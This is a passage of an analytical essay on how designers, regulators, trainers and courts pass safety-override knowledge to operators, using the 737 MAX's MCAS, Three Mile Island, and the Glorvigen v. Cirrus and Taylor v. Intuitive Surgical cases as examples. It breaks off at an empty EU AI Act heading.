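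| The designer writes the manual | When to override, how, and what happens next | The function that can fail, or the signs of its failure | An engineer who compares the manual with the hazard analysis |
| The regulator sets minimum training | Which differences from the old machine matter | Any change that the designer described as minor | Evaluation pilots, if someone shows them the failure |
| The trainer writes a syllabus | Practice at recognising the failure | Anything missing from the manual or the regulator's list | An instructor who follows incidents elsewhere |
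| The operator learns it | The ability to recognise the failure unprompted | Whatever the operator forgets or never practised | An examiner who presents the failure without warning |

An omission gets harder to notice at each step. An engineer who reads in a hazard analysis that pilots will respond within four seconds can ask who will teach them to do it, but an airline instructor whose manual does not mention the function has no reason to ask whether pilots need training on it.

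The best place to look for a gap is therefore the design stage. A US law of December 2020 bars the FAA from letting manufacturers approve their own safety-critical design features until the agency has checked the assumptions about human behaviour behind those features. A year later, the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) still urged the FAA to put this requirement into practice.

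### Level B as a design goal

Boeing decided how much training the 737 MAX should require long before the FAA evaluated the aircraft. The FAA grades the training pilots need to switch between versions of an aircraft on a scale from Level A to Level E. At Level A, a pilot reads a bulletin or some highlighted pages, and nobody checks what the pilot remembers. Level B is for changes with minor effects on procedures, and a pilot can complete it with a computer course and a self-test. Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself.

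Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 NG to need no more than 16 hours of Level B training to fly the 737 MAX. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that this was "a design objective". Boeing announced in July 2014 that these pilots would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA made its provisional decision on training. The FAA settled on Level B and estimated that pilots could finish the course in about two hours.

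Airlines had good reasons to want training that did not require a simulator. In January 2020, American Airlines had one MAX simulator for 4,200 pilots of the 737. If it ran 18 hours a day and trained two pilots per three-hour session, training them all would take 350 days. Southwest, with three simulators and nearly 10,000 pilots, would need about nine months. In 2015, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, warned colleagues that a training requirement above Level B would be "unrecoverable" for some early customers because there were too few simulators.

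Boeing also stood to lose money directly. Under a contract signed in December 2011, it would pay Southwest $1 million for every MAX it delivered if, for any reason, Southwest's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. If the FAA required simulator training or more than ten hours of training, Boeing would also reimburse Southwest's direct training costs beyond ten hours.

The House Committee calculated that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million under this contract. That figure appears to be an upper limit. It matches a count of the 34 aircraft Southwest already had, the 246 it had on order and the 115 it had the option to buy. It also depends on a simulator requirement making the two models non-interchangeable, although pilots who had completed the session could presumably have flown both.

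Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, said they knew little about the contract and had not helped to negotiate it. They defended the Level B goal on safety grounds. Leverkuhn described a pilot who flies an NG from Houston to Kansas City and then a MAX to Detroit. If the two handle alike, the pilot does not have to keep in mind which one it is. This is a sound reason to make the aircraft similar, but a pilot who switches between them also has more need to know about any difference that remains.

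The goal influenced Boeing's design as well as its training. According to the House Committee, Boeing left out a synthetic airspeed indicator, which estimates the aircraft's speed from other data, partly because it might have led to a simulator requirement. The goal also influenced Boeing's checklists. In July 2014 Forkner advised a colleague to choose the option with the least risk to Level B, and to present one action involving trim as "a very intuitive basic pilot skill". The colleague feared that it was no longer intuitive for younger pilots or those who relied heavily on automation. Forkner replied that this was "probably true, but it's the box we're painted into with the Level B training ..."

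A designer should find out what pilots can do and then decide how much training they need. In this exchange, the training level was already fixed, so Forkner chose an assumption about pilots that would fit it.

### MCAS as part of an older function

MCAS threatened the Level B goal because it was new to commercial aircraft. In May 2013, Boeing employees met to discuss what to call it. According to an entry in Boeing's tracking system, every new "buzzword" cost the company and its customers money through changes to manuals and training. The minutes, sent round in June, recorded a warning that if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact".

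The group decided to use the name MCAS only inside Boeing and to describe the system to outsiders as an addition to the older Speed Trim function. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work for the FAA agreed to the plan.

Boeing told the House Committee in 2020 that it had never hidden MCAS, and that its employees had repeatedly mentioned it by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers and had called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing gave the FAA this information and that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. The minutes are still damaging because they record cost and training as the reasons for describing MCAS that way, with no discussion of what would be clearest to a pilot.

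The description also hid the difference between MCAS and Speed Trim, which pilots needed to recognise. NG pilots were used to seeing Speed Trim turn the trim wheel in normal flight. Indonesian investigators thought a crew who had not heard of MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim, although MCAS moved the stabiliser faster. If the FAA had classed MCAS as a separate function, somebody would have had to explain to pilots how to tell the two apart.

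Boeing had another chance to make pilots aware of MCAS. A design memo from November 2012 included a cockpit light to show that MCAS had failed to activate. Boeing dropped the separate light and used the existing speed trim failure light instead. The separate light would probably have stayed dark on the accident flights, where MCAS activated when it should not have. But Boeing would have had to explain the light in the manual, and pilots would have learned that MCAS existed.

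### Three hours in March 2016

On the morning of 30 March 2016, the MAX's senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS operate at lower speeds and move the stabiliser about four times as far. At 11:16 the same morning, Forkner emailed the FAA to ask whether Boeing could remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual and training material. He wrote that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope".

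The FAA official who agreed to the removal did not know about the redesign. The House Committee could not establish whether Forkner did. Leverkuhn and Teal both thought somebody should have told Forkner, but neither was sure anyone had. Even if everyone acted in good faith, the FAA approved the removal based on a description that had gone out of date that morning.

Forkner's description of MCAS as "transparent" also applied only when the system was working, because pilots would not notice it then. They would need to override it only when it was failing, and they would clearly notice it in that case. Boeing's hazard analysis assumed that they would stop it. Before removing MCAS from the manual, somebody should have checked whether the analysis depended on pilots responding to it.

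Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, defended the omission at a hearing in October 2019. He said Boeing intended to give pilots the material they needed to fly the aircraft, "rather than try to educate them on the system details", and that it avoided adding more information than was useful to them.

This argument has some merit. A pilot fighting a runaway stabiliser needs to know which switches to use, and a description of the software would not help at that moment. Manuals are already long, and every extra page leaves pilots with less attention for the rest. If the runaway procedure had described what an MCAS failure looked like, pilots might have managed without knowing the system's name. But the procedure described continuous movement, and MCAS moved the stabiliser intermittently, so pilots needed at least enough "system detail" to know that the procedure still applied.

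In January 2019, three months after the Lion Air crash, Boeing told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manuals were still valid. At a hearing that October, John Hamilton, its chief engineer for commercial aircraft, said Boeing would add more information to the manuals because it now understood that pilots wanted it.

### What the regulator and the airlines could see

In May 2015 the FAA group in Seattle that would set the training level wrote that it disagreed with Boeing's plan to train pilots without a simulator. It listed six systems that might need more training, and thought three of them were likely to need a simulator. MCAS was not on the list. Boeing had described MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, and it was also much weaker then than it later became. The FAA later accepted that Boeing had resolved its concerns about the other systems.

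The change to the cutout switches was also lost at this step. Baker and Gates found that the FAA's list of differences recorded it only as new labelling, so an instructor working from that entry would have taught pilots that the labels were new. Crews trained to flip both switches would have noticed no difference until they wanted to restore electric trim without the automatic trim.

Information about MCAS did reach at least one airline. In July 2014 Forkner and a colleague gave Southwest a 75-page presentation on MAX training. Two of the slides described MCAS as operating near a stall and moving the stabiliser nose-down by itself when the angle of attack was too high. But the union representing Southwest's pilots said they first heard about MCAS after the Lion Air crash.

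It is not clear why the information stopped at Southwest. The slides described MCAS as a weak function that pilots would almost never encounter, and Boeing later removed MCAS from the documents it gave airlines. A training manager who remembered the slides could reasonably have concluded that the function no longer mattered.

Some airlines wanted more than the minimum training. In June 2017 one was considering a three-hour simulator session for its MAX pilots. Forkner replied that Boeing did not see the benefit of the session, since the procedures were essentially the same, and the airline dropped the idea. That week Forkner also complained to a colleague that Lion Air might need a simulator, "maybe because of their own stupidity".

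This session might well not have prevented the first crash. The airline's instructors would have had no reason to practise an MCAS failure when their manual did not mention MCAS. They might have practised an ordinary runaway stabiliser, which would have helped pilots use the cutout switches but not recognise the less familiar form of the problem that an MCAS failure produces.

### How much crews and airlines could have done

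Boeing and the FAA both argued that the pilots shared responsibility for the accidents. In February 2019, less than a month before the Ethiopian crash, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the leaders of the House Committee that the Lion Air crash was a "one off" and attributed it to poor pilot performance.

In December 2022, the NTSB published comments on Ethiopia's final report on the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. It agreed that MCAS had helped cause the crash, but said the crew could have recovered if they had used electric trim and managed the engines' thrust properly. It also wanted the report to list the airline's failure to prepare its crews as a contributing factor. Boeing and the FAA had sent out instructions for this fault four months before the accident.

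This argument is much stronger against Ethiopian Airlines than against Lion Air because of the timing. Lion Air could not have taught its pilots about a function missing from their manuals. Ethiopian Airlines had a description of the fault and a list of its signs, and could have had crews rehearse the response before anyone required it. The Lion Air crew who landed safely the day before the first crash had also shown that pilots could deal with the fault without knowing about MCAS.

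But the instructions didn't put enough emphasis on trimming before using the cutout switches. An airline that rehearsed the instructions exactly as written could have sent out crews who made the same mistake. It might also have had trouble finding a reliable simulator. In February 2018 a Boeing employee counted 180 open discrepancy reports on a MAX simulator near London, although Boeing later said it was confident that all its MAX simulators were working effectively.

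The errors of individual crews matter less to a designer than to an accident investigator. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, told Congress in May 2019 that a manufacturer selling aircraft all over the world needed the pilots there to know how to operate them, and that "the airplane has to be trained to the lowest common denominator". Boeing's safety case relied on every crew responding correctly. Evidence that a better-prepared crew would have survived shows both that Ethiopian Airlines could have done more and that Boeing's assumption was wrong for some of its customers.

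The House Committee's account comes from the staff of one party and focuses on Boeing and the FAA. Its criticism of Boeing's motives is debatable, but its evidence on what Boeing left out is stronger because it comes largely from dated emails and Boeing's records.

### Three Mile Island: operators did what they had learned

MAX pilots had no rule for when to override MCAS. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had a clear rule for when to override an automatic system, but it was wrong for the accident they faced. The main account is *The Need For Change* (1979), by the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, often called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny.

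In this type of reactor, water carries heat away from the core under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds water with steam above it, controls the pressure. A relief valve at the top of the tank opens if the pressure gets too high. Operators treated the water level in the tank as a sign of how much water was in the whole system.

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant opened as intended but did not close again. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it was closed. Coolant escaped through the open valve for more than two hours.

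The emergency cooling system started automatically and began pumping water into the reactor at 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rise. They had learned in training to keep it at a specified level and not to let the plant "go solid", meaning fill completely with water. Without a cushion of steam, a small change in temperature can cause a large change in pressure. They therefore cut the emergency cooling to less than 100 gallons a minute.

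A leak at the top of the pressurizer made its water level misleading. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The gauge showed plenty of water while the reactor was running out. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and was severely damaged.

The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not overridden the emergency cooling. The commission expected the radiation released to have a negligible effect on people's physical health, but estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion, or more if the plant could not be repaired.

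The rule about the water level made sense in the situations the operators had practised. It needed an exception for when the level rose while pressure fell, because following the rule in that one case would damage the reactor. Operators should then have kept the emergency cooling running. The simulator on which they trained could not produce that combination, so they could practise for years without encountering it.

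### Who was responsible for the training

Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, was legally responsible for training its operators but lacked the expertise to do it alone. It paid Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor's cooling and steam system, to provide part of the training. Babcock & Wilcox was responsible only for that part. Its instructors did not know exactly which procedures the plant was using and had little contact with the company's own designers. They wrote the courses themselves, without a formal syllabus.

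The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not catch the problem. Training at Three Mile Island met the commission's standard, and the plant's candidates scored above the national average on its licensing exams. A candidate could fail the questions on emergency procedures and still pass with a high enough average. More importantly, even a perfect score would not have helped, because operators who had learned the rule thoroughly would have been more likely to cut back the cooling.

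The hazard analysis had shaped the training too. Reviews of new plants concentrated on single failures and on the sudden break of a large pipe. People could not react to a large break in time, so automatic systems have to handle it, and the analysts had little reason to study what operators might do. Smaller leaks develop slowly and leave much more to the operator. The training followed the same priorities and did not prepare operators for accidents with two independent failures.

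### The warning from Davis-Besse

Almost the same thing had happened eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same supplier. The relief valve stuck open, the water level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The mistake did no serious harm because the reactor was at only 9% of full power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day, defends the Three Mile Island crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

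After Davis-Besse, people in three organisations recognised the danger.

| When | Who gave the warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| January 1978 | An NRC official, who pointed out that operators were likely to make this error | The NRC did not notify the utilities |
| About February 1978 | A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, who urged the company to give operators clear instructions | Babcock & Wilcox issued no new instructions in the next 13 months |
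| April 1978 | An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another power company, whose analysis went to Babcock & Wilcox | Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply and did not tell its other customers |

The Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in the memo that if the same event had happened at full power, damage to the fuel would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable". The Kemeny Commission found that the warning "fell between the cracks" and that the company could have prevented the accident by acting on it.

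Relief valves had also stuck open nine times at plants with the company's reactors, but the company did not tell its customers or emphasise the problem in its training. One had stuck at Three Mile Island about a year before the accident, and Metropolitan Edison responded by installing the indicator light that later misled its operators.

Even if Babcock & Wilcox had written to every plant, the warning might not have reached the control room. At Three Mile Island, analysts without a nuclear background screened reports from other plants. The reports sometimes took months to reach the training department, where they could wait months more for the person assigned to read them. Operators had one two-hour class a year on what had happened at other plants. An urgent letter from the supplier might have moved faster than a routine report, but only if somebody at the plant had treated it as urgent.

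### A missing condition and a wrong one

These two training failures led to opposite mistakes. The pilots of Lion Air flight 610 had no description that matched what they were seeing, and they never used the cutout switches. The operators at Three Mile Island thought they recognised their situation and overrode a system that was protecting them. More practice at the existing drills might have made the pilots a little quicker to consider the switches, but it would probably have strengthened the wrong habit in the operators.

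An ordinary exam would have missed both problems, because examiners write the questions from the same material as the course. To find them, a trainer would have to reproduce the failure without telling operators what it was, and watch what they did. The simulator also has to be accurate enough to show where the lesson is wrong, whereas the old Babcock & Wilcox simulator would have confirmed the rule about the water level every time.

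Investigators are more likely to discover a wrong rule in service before it causes a disaster. When operators follow the rule and something goes wrong, an investigator can see that they did what they had learned. Davis-Besse provided this evidence, and several engineers understood it, but the industry lacked a reliable way to get the correction to the other plants.

A condition missing from the manual or syllabus may go unnoticed until the failure occurs. The MAX flew passengers for 17 months before the Lion Air crash, and in that time a pilot who had never heard of MCAS would usually have flown just as well as one who had. Waiting for reports from airlines is therefore a poor way to find such a gap. The designer has to check that every response in the hazard analysis also appears in the manual and the syllabus.

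### When one party saves and another pays

A manufacturer normally pays to design an aircraft, while airlines pay to train their pilots. In a hypothetical case, a new function could confuse pilots when it fails. The manufacturer can redesign it for $50 million so that pilots need no extra training, or the airlines can train 20,000 pilots at $5,000 each, for a total of $100 million. The redesign is cheaper overall, but a manufacturer that doesn't pay for training saves $50 million by leaving the problem to the airlines.

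One solution is a contract that makes the manufacturer pay for training. The Southwest agreement did something like this, and in principle it gave Boeing a good reason to build an aircraft that was easy to learn. However, the manufacturer can instead persuade the regulator that the function needs neither training nor a design that is easier to learn.

| Choice | Cost to manufacturer if airlines pay for training | Cost to manufacturer if it pays for training | Are pilots prepared for the failure? |
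|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign the function | $50 million | $50 million | Yes, because they need no extra training |
| Train the pilots | 0 | $100 million | Yes |
| Do neither | 0 | 0 | No |

A contract that makes the manufacturer pay for required training makes redesign more attractive than training, but doing neither is still cheapest until there is an accident. It also gives the manufacturer a new reason to play down the function, to avoid a training requirement. Part of the Southwest agreement had this weakness, because Boeing's duty to reimburse training costs depended on what the FAA required, and Boeing could influence that by how it described the aircraft.

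A better contract would base the payment on how pilots perform. An independent group could put ordinary airline pilots through the short course and then test them in a simulator, without warning, on the new aircraft's most serious failures. If too many failed, the manufacturer would have to pay for more training or change the design. Removing a function from the manual would then no longer save the manufacturer money, though the tests would take scarce simulator time and the group would still need an honest list of failures to choose from.

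Accidents eventually cost the manufacturer money. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation put Boeing's losses from the MAX crashes and grounding, which followed the deaths of 346 people, at more than $20 billion. The $400 million that Boeing might have owed Southwest is 2% of $20 billion. Counting only money and only this contract, Boeing could expect to lose by avoiding the payment if doing so raised the chance of such a disaster by more than two percentage points.

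The decision-makers faced more immediate pressures. Forkner wrote in December 2014 that if Boeing lost Level B, the blame would be "thrown squarely on my shoulders". In September 2016, a month after the FAA's provisional approval, Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for helping to develop the Level B course. An employee who insisted on describing MCAS in full would have risked the blame and given up the award to prevent an accident that probably seemed very unlikely.

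Most airlines had little reason to object, since a short course saved them money too and let them put the aircraft into service sooner. Pilots and passengers had the most to lose from poor training, but neither was a party to the contract.

Cost was a much smaller factor at Three Mile Island. A letter to the plants would have cost Babcock & Wilcox very little, and the Kemeny Commission attributed the lost warning mainly to poor communication and divided responsibility. Changing who paid for training would probably not have helped. Babcock & Wilcox needed someone whose job was to get the engineer's instructions to every plant, and each plant needed someone to check that its operators had learned them.

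## How regulators and courts divide the duty to train

Before the MAX crashes and the accident at Three Mile Island, nobody was responsible for the whole process of passing lessons from engineers to operators. Regulators have since divided that responsibility more clearly, and courts have had to decide who pays damages when someone fails to do their part. The arrangements differ in who decides what operators must learn, who teaches it, who checks that they have learned it, and who is liable if they have not.

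| Setting | Who decides what to teach | Who teaches it | Who checks the operator | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airlines | The manufacturer proposes a minimum course, and an FAA board tests it | The airline or a training centre | FAA inspectors, or examiners with FAA approval | The airline, the manufacturer or both, under ordinary injury law |
| European airlines | The manufacturer writes a minimum syllabus, and EASA approves it | The airline or a training organisation | Examiners with a certificate from an aviation authority | The airline, the manufacturer or both, under ordinary injury law |
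| US nuclear plants | The plant's owner, from an analysis of each job | The plant's owner | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses each operator | Whoever is at fault, with insurance that the owner must carry |
| A private aircraft in Minnesota | The manufacturer, if it offers a course with the sale | A flight school under contract to the manufacturer | The school's instructor | Not the manufacturer, in negligence, if its written instructions were adequate |
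| A surgical robot in Washington State | The manufacturer for its own course, and the hospital for permission to use the robot | The manufacturer, with supervised first operations | The hospital | The manufacturer for inadequate warnings, the hospital for approving an unfit surgeon, and the surgeon for careless surgery |
| High-risk AI in the EU | The company using the system, guided by the developer's instructions | Usually the company using it | The company using it | Regulators can fine either company, and other laws govern compensation |

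### The US Flight Standardization Board

While the FAA is certifying a large aircraft, it sets up a Flight Standardization Board, a group of its own inspectors and specialists. The manufacturer proposes a minimum training course, and the board tests it on pilots who have never trained on the aircraft, according to the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board (FSB)*. The board then publishes a report, which each airline uses to build its own course. The FAA inspector responsible for that airline must approve the course.

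For a new version of an existing aircraft, the board can choose from three main tests, which the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025) describes:

1. Pilots who know the old version take a flight check in it, and then a check on the differences in the new one. If they pass, the differences need only Level A or B training, which means reading or a computer course.
2. Pilots with no training on the new version fly selected manoeuvres in both, so that the board can compare how they handle. If the two differ too much, pilots need Level E training and a separate qualification.
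3. Pilots take the manufacturer's proposed course and a check, then fly realistic trips with typical weather, routes and air traffic control.

The realistic trips are the part most likely to show whether pilots can recognise a failure. The FAA concedes in its guidance that an ordinary check samples a pilot's skills in a "limited and highly structured environment". When the board picks scenarios for the trips, it should consider how quickly pilots would discover and correct each failure.

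However, a manufacturer that proposes no more than Level B training may never reach this test, because the board can stop after the first one. The board can even assign Level A or B by analysis, without anyone flying, if the changes do not affect handling and make no significant difference to systems or procedures. How a manufacturer first describes a change therefore still influences whether anyone tests pilots on it.

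Level A training is suitable only for information that pilots could forget without affecting safety, so it clearly does not cover a function that pilots have to stop when it fails. Level B, which the FAA chose for the MAX, has looser conditions and covers systems that are "functionally similar" to the old ones. Boeing might have argued that MCAS was similar to Speed Trim in this way.

The board sets the level of checking separately from the level of training. It can also set how often pilots must practise an emergency that examiners don't include in every check. Otherwise, a pilot could pass checks for years without having to handle that emergency.

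### What the 2020 law changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, after the two MAX crashes. Manufacturers still propose the training and airlines still provide it, but manufacturers now have to give the FAA more information to judge it by. The FAA's 2025 guidance, which puts parts of the law into practice, asks for:

- what crews need to know to respond as the safety assessment assumes, if the manufacturer gave a failure a less severe rating because it expected pilots to intervene
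- how any system on a large aircraft could fail dangerously if it acts on the flight controls without a pilot's command, or if the aircraft needs its software to meet the handling rules
- on airliners with 30 or more seats, the reasons for assuming that pilots will respond in a certain way, and how long they have before the effects get worse.

The second item describes systems like MCAS almost exactly. The third applies to failures rated "major" or worse, so Boeing would have had to justify its expectation that pilots would deal with an MCAS failure quickly.

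But the first and third items exclude failures already "proven or studied through historic operational data". Airlines had decades of experience with runaway stabilisers, and Boeing considered an MCAS failure to be one. Another manufacturer could make the same argument, and the FAA would have to notice that the new failure looks different to a pilot. The guidance is not itself legally binding, although the law separately requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information.

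The law also brought airline pilots into the board's tests, and the FAA's *Notice 8900.684* guides the agency's evaluation staff on using them. The manufacturer nominates the pilots, the board decides whether to accept them, and the FAA and the manufacturer agree on how many will take part. Manufacturers have an incentive to nominate good pilots, so the board will need to reject some of them to learn how slower pilots respond.

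### Europe's operational suitability data

EASA gives the manufacturer a more formal role. It reasoned in *Operational Suitability Data* (2011), which proposed the present system, that data specific to an aircraft type must come from the aircraft's designer. These data include a minimum syllabus for pilots and the reference data that regulators need to approve simulators. Airlines and training organisations then develop their own courses from the data (European Defence Agency, 2025).

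Some of the syllabus is compulsory. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Operational Suitability Data (OSD) Flight Crew Data (CS-FCD)* (2018) makes "training areas of special emphasis" mandatory. These areas cover the particular knowledge and skills that pilots need to fly the aircraft safely. The day-by-day training outline is only a recommendation. EASA's question-and-answer document *Operational Suitability Data (OSD) for flight crew (FC)* explains that mandatory elements "have the status of a rule" and that airlines can use a separate procedure to depart from non-mandatory ones.

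If the approved data for an aircraft listed a false stall warning as an area of special emphasis, every European airline flying it would have to teach that failure. An airline would have little reason to teach a failure that the manufacturer had left out of the data. For a new version of an existing aircraft, EASA evaluates the differences at the manufacturer's request. Manufacturers with the right authorisation can approve minor changes to the data themselves, so their own staff may decide which changes are minor.

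The European system has stronger rules for passing information along. A manufacturer must make the data, and every later change, available to all the EU airlines it knows are flying the aircraft. If Babcock & Wilcox had had a similar duty, its engineer's warning might have reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

Training providers have two years to add the mandatory elements after EASA first approves the data. The rules set no clear deadline for later changes, but EASA considers three months reasonable. Three months would be slow for a newly discovered danger, given that the second MAX crash came less than five months after the first. Regulators can act faster by issuing an emergency order, as the FAA did after the Lion Air crash.

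### Nuclear plants after 1979

After Three Mile Island, the Kemeny Commission recommended accredited training institutions and ready access to simulators for every utility. Plants and regulators have since adopted a version of both, and the plant's owner is responsible for most of the training.

Under federal rules, a plant has to develop its training in five steps. Its staff analyse each job, write down what a trained person should be able to do, design a course to teach it, test whether trainees have mastered it, and revise the course based on how they perform at work. The last step gives a plant a chance to find a bad rule, such as the one about the pressurizer's water level, before it causes an accident, but only if someone recognises that a mistake at work came from the training.

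Power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979 to raise standards across the industry. Its specialists review each plant's training, and a separate board decides whether to accredit the training. This gives plants an outside opinion in addition to the NRC's.

Since 1987, NRC rules have also required part of the operator licensing test to take place on a simulator, which at most plants is a copy of the plant's own control room. The simulator must respond as the plant would, both in normal operation and in accidents. Plants may write the tests for new operators, but the NRC must approve them, and its examiners conduct the practical part. Licensed operators take a practical test every year and a written test at least every two years.

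Training everyone on a copy of their own controls is easier for a nuclear plant than for an airline, because a plant has only a few crews and they all use the same control room.

The Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents, requires a reactor's owner to carry insurance that covers anyone legally liable, including the reactor's supplier. Victims can therefore draw on the same insurance whether the owner or the supplier was at fault. This protects victims but gives a supplier less financial reason to make sure its warnings reach the plants.

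### Glorvigen v. Cirrus: the missing flight lesson

Private pilots have no airline to train them, so they may depend on whatever course comes with the aircraft. In *Glorvigen v. Cirrus Design Corp* (2012), Justice G. Barry Anderson, writing for the Minnesota Supreme Court, described what happened to one such pilot.

Gary Prokop bought a Cirrus SR22 in December 2002, after at least 200 hours in an older Cessna. The SR22 cruised about a third faster and, unlike the Cessna, had an autopilot. Prokop's licence covered only flights in good visibility. A pilot without instrument training who flies into cloud can quickly lose all sense of which way the aircraft is turning, and in an SR22 the correct response was to switch on the autopilot. Switching it on is the opposite of an override, because the pilot has to trust the machine over their own senses. But as with an override, the pilot has to recognise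 the moment and act in time.

Cirrus included two days of training in the price and hired the University of North Dakota Aerospace Foundation to provide it. In Flight Lesson 4a, the pilot was supposed to wear a hood that blocked the view outside, switch on the autopilot and make a 180-degree turn, as if leaving a cloud. The instructor usually marked each manoeuvre Prokop completed on the syllabus, but this lesson had no marks, and Prokop's logbooks did not show it either. The instructor testified to giving the lesson and forgetting to record it.

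On 18 January 2003, Prokop took off before dawn with a friend, James Kosak, to watch their sons play hockey. He had phoned twice that morning for weather information, and an expert witness later said the flight was legal, though the conditions were not ideal. The aircraft ran into turbulence soon after take-off. The expert thought Prokop had decided to turn back but lost sight of the horizon and became disoriented. Prokop never switched on the autopilot, and the SR22 stalled and crashed, killing both men.

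Both families sued. The jury found Cirrus and the foundation each 37.5% at fault and Prokop 25%. It awarded $7.4 million to Kosak's family and $12 million to Prokop's. MPR News' *Court* (2012) put the total at more than $16 million, which is about the sum of the two awards after reducing the one to Prokop's family by Prokop's share of the fault.

An appeals court threw out the award in 2011, and the Supreme Court agreed. The majority held that Cirrus had a duty to warn buyers of dangers, which included giving adequate instructions for safe use. Cirrus had explained the autopilot procedure in handbooks, diagrams and a slide presentation, and nobody argued that these were inaccurate or incomplete. The families could not cite a case from any court that required a manufacturer to provide training to meet its duty to warn, and the majority declined to impose that requirement.

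The families also argued that Cirrus had taken on a duty to give the lesson by promising it. The majority replied that the promise came from the sales contract, so breaking it might support a claim for breach of contract but not for negligence. The court therefore did not rule on whether the missing lesson had caused the crash.

Two justices dissented. Justice Paul Anderson wrote that everyone agreed Cirrus had a duty to warn, so it was for the jury to decide whether written instructions were enough. The jury had heard the foundation's own director of Cirrus training say that for this lesson "you can't just do it on the ground". Cirrus had warned that if it lost, even coffee pot makers would have to train their customers. Anderson called the comparison absurd, because the care the law expects already depends on how dangerous a product is. He also argued that a contract does not normally prevent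 people from suing over an injury. For example, a passenger hurt in a taxi can sue the driver for negligence despite their contract.

The dissent's view of learning fits the evidence better. Even practice did not always prepare the pilots in Casner's experiment, and Prokop had only read about this emergency and watched slides. The majority's rule does let manufacturers offer lessons without risking a negligence claim if one goes wrong, and some might have stopped offering them if the dissent had prevailed. But the rule may also leave a passenger like Kosak, who had no contract with Cirrus, with no claim against the company over a missing lesson.

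The decision binds only courts applying Minnesota law. Courts elsewhere can decide differently, and the dissent cited a Maryland ruling that lets people sue for negligence over some contractual duties when the likely harm is personal injury. The decision also does not affect the FAA's training rules.

### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical: warning the hospital too

In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court considered who must receive a manufacturer's warnings when a hospital buys a machine and a surgeon uses it. Justice Owens wrote the majority opinion. The machine was the da Vinci, a robot that surgeons control remotely to operate through small cuts. It does not act on its own, so the case was not about an override, but surgeons still have to learn when the robot is unsuitable.

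Intuitive Surgical, which makes the surgical robot, required surgeons to perform two supervised operations. Harrison Medical Center let surgeons use the robot alone after those two, while another hospital in the state required three and a third required four. Experts testified that surgeons do not feel confident with the robot until they have done 150 to 250 procedures.

Scott Bildsten, a surgeon with 15 years' experience of conventional prostate surgery, performed a first unsupervised operation with the robot in September 2008. The patient, Fred Taylor, was a poor choice by the manufacturer's own guidelines:

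| Manufacturer's advice | This operation |
|---|---|
| Choose patients with a body mass index below 30 | Taylor's was 39 |
| Avoid patients who have had lower abdominal surgery | Taylor had had three such operations |
| Tilt the patient steeply, head down | The surgeon did not, because of Taylor's weight |

During the operation, Bildsten discovered a tear in Taylor's rectum and switched to open surgery. Taylor suffered lasting injuries and died about four years later. A doctor testified that the complications had hastened the death.

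The surgeon and the hospital settled before trial. The jury found that Intuitive Surgical had not been negligent in warning or instructing the surgeon. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury that the manufacturer also had a duty to warn the hospital. It also ruled that the family would have to prove only that the manufacturer's warnings were inadequate, not that the manufacturer had been careless.

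Under a rule called the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who decides what to tell them. Intuitive Surgical argued that warning the surgeon should also meet any duty to warn the hospital. The majority disagreed, because the hospital decides which surgeons may use the robot and needs to know the risks to set its requirements. Owens compared the company to an aircraft manufacturer, which would not give the manual only to the pilots, because "the airline owner needs a copy as well."

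Justice Madsen agreed in dissent that the manufacturer owed the hospital a warning, but thought only the hospital could sue if the manufacturer failed to give one. In the commentary *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*, appellate lawyer Miller (2017) called the ruling a "significant and unwarranted expansion" of the law.

Warning the hospital might have helped, even though the surgeon had the guidelines and went ahead anyway. A hospital that knew them could have insisted on an easier patient for a surgeon's first unsupervised operation, or on more supervised operations beforehand. The majority did not decide whether Intuitive Surgical had failed to warn Harrison.

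The decision binds only courts applying Washington law, and it does not contradict Glorvigen. Taylor had argued at trial that the manufacturer had a duty to train surgeons, but did not raise that argument before the Supreme Court. Both cases therefore concerned what information a manufacturer must provide, and neither required the manufacturer to make sure that anyone had learned to use its product.

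### The EU AI Act

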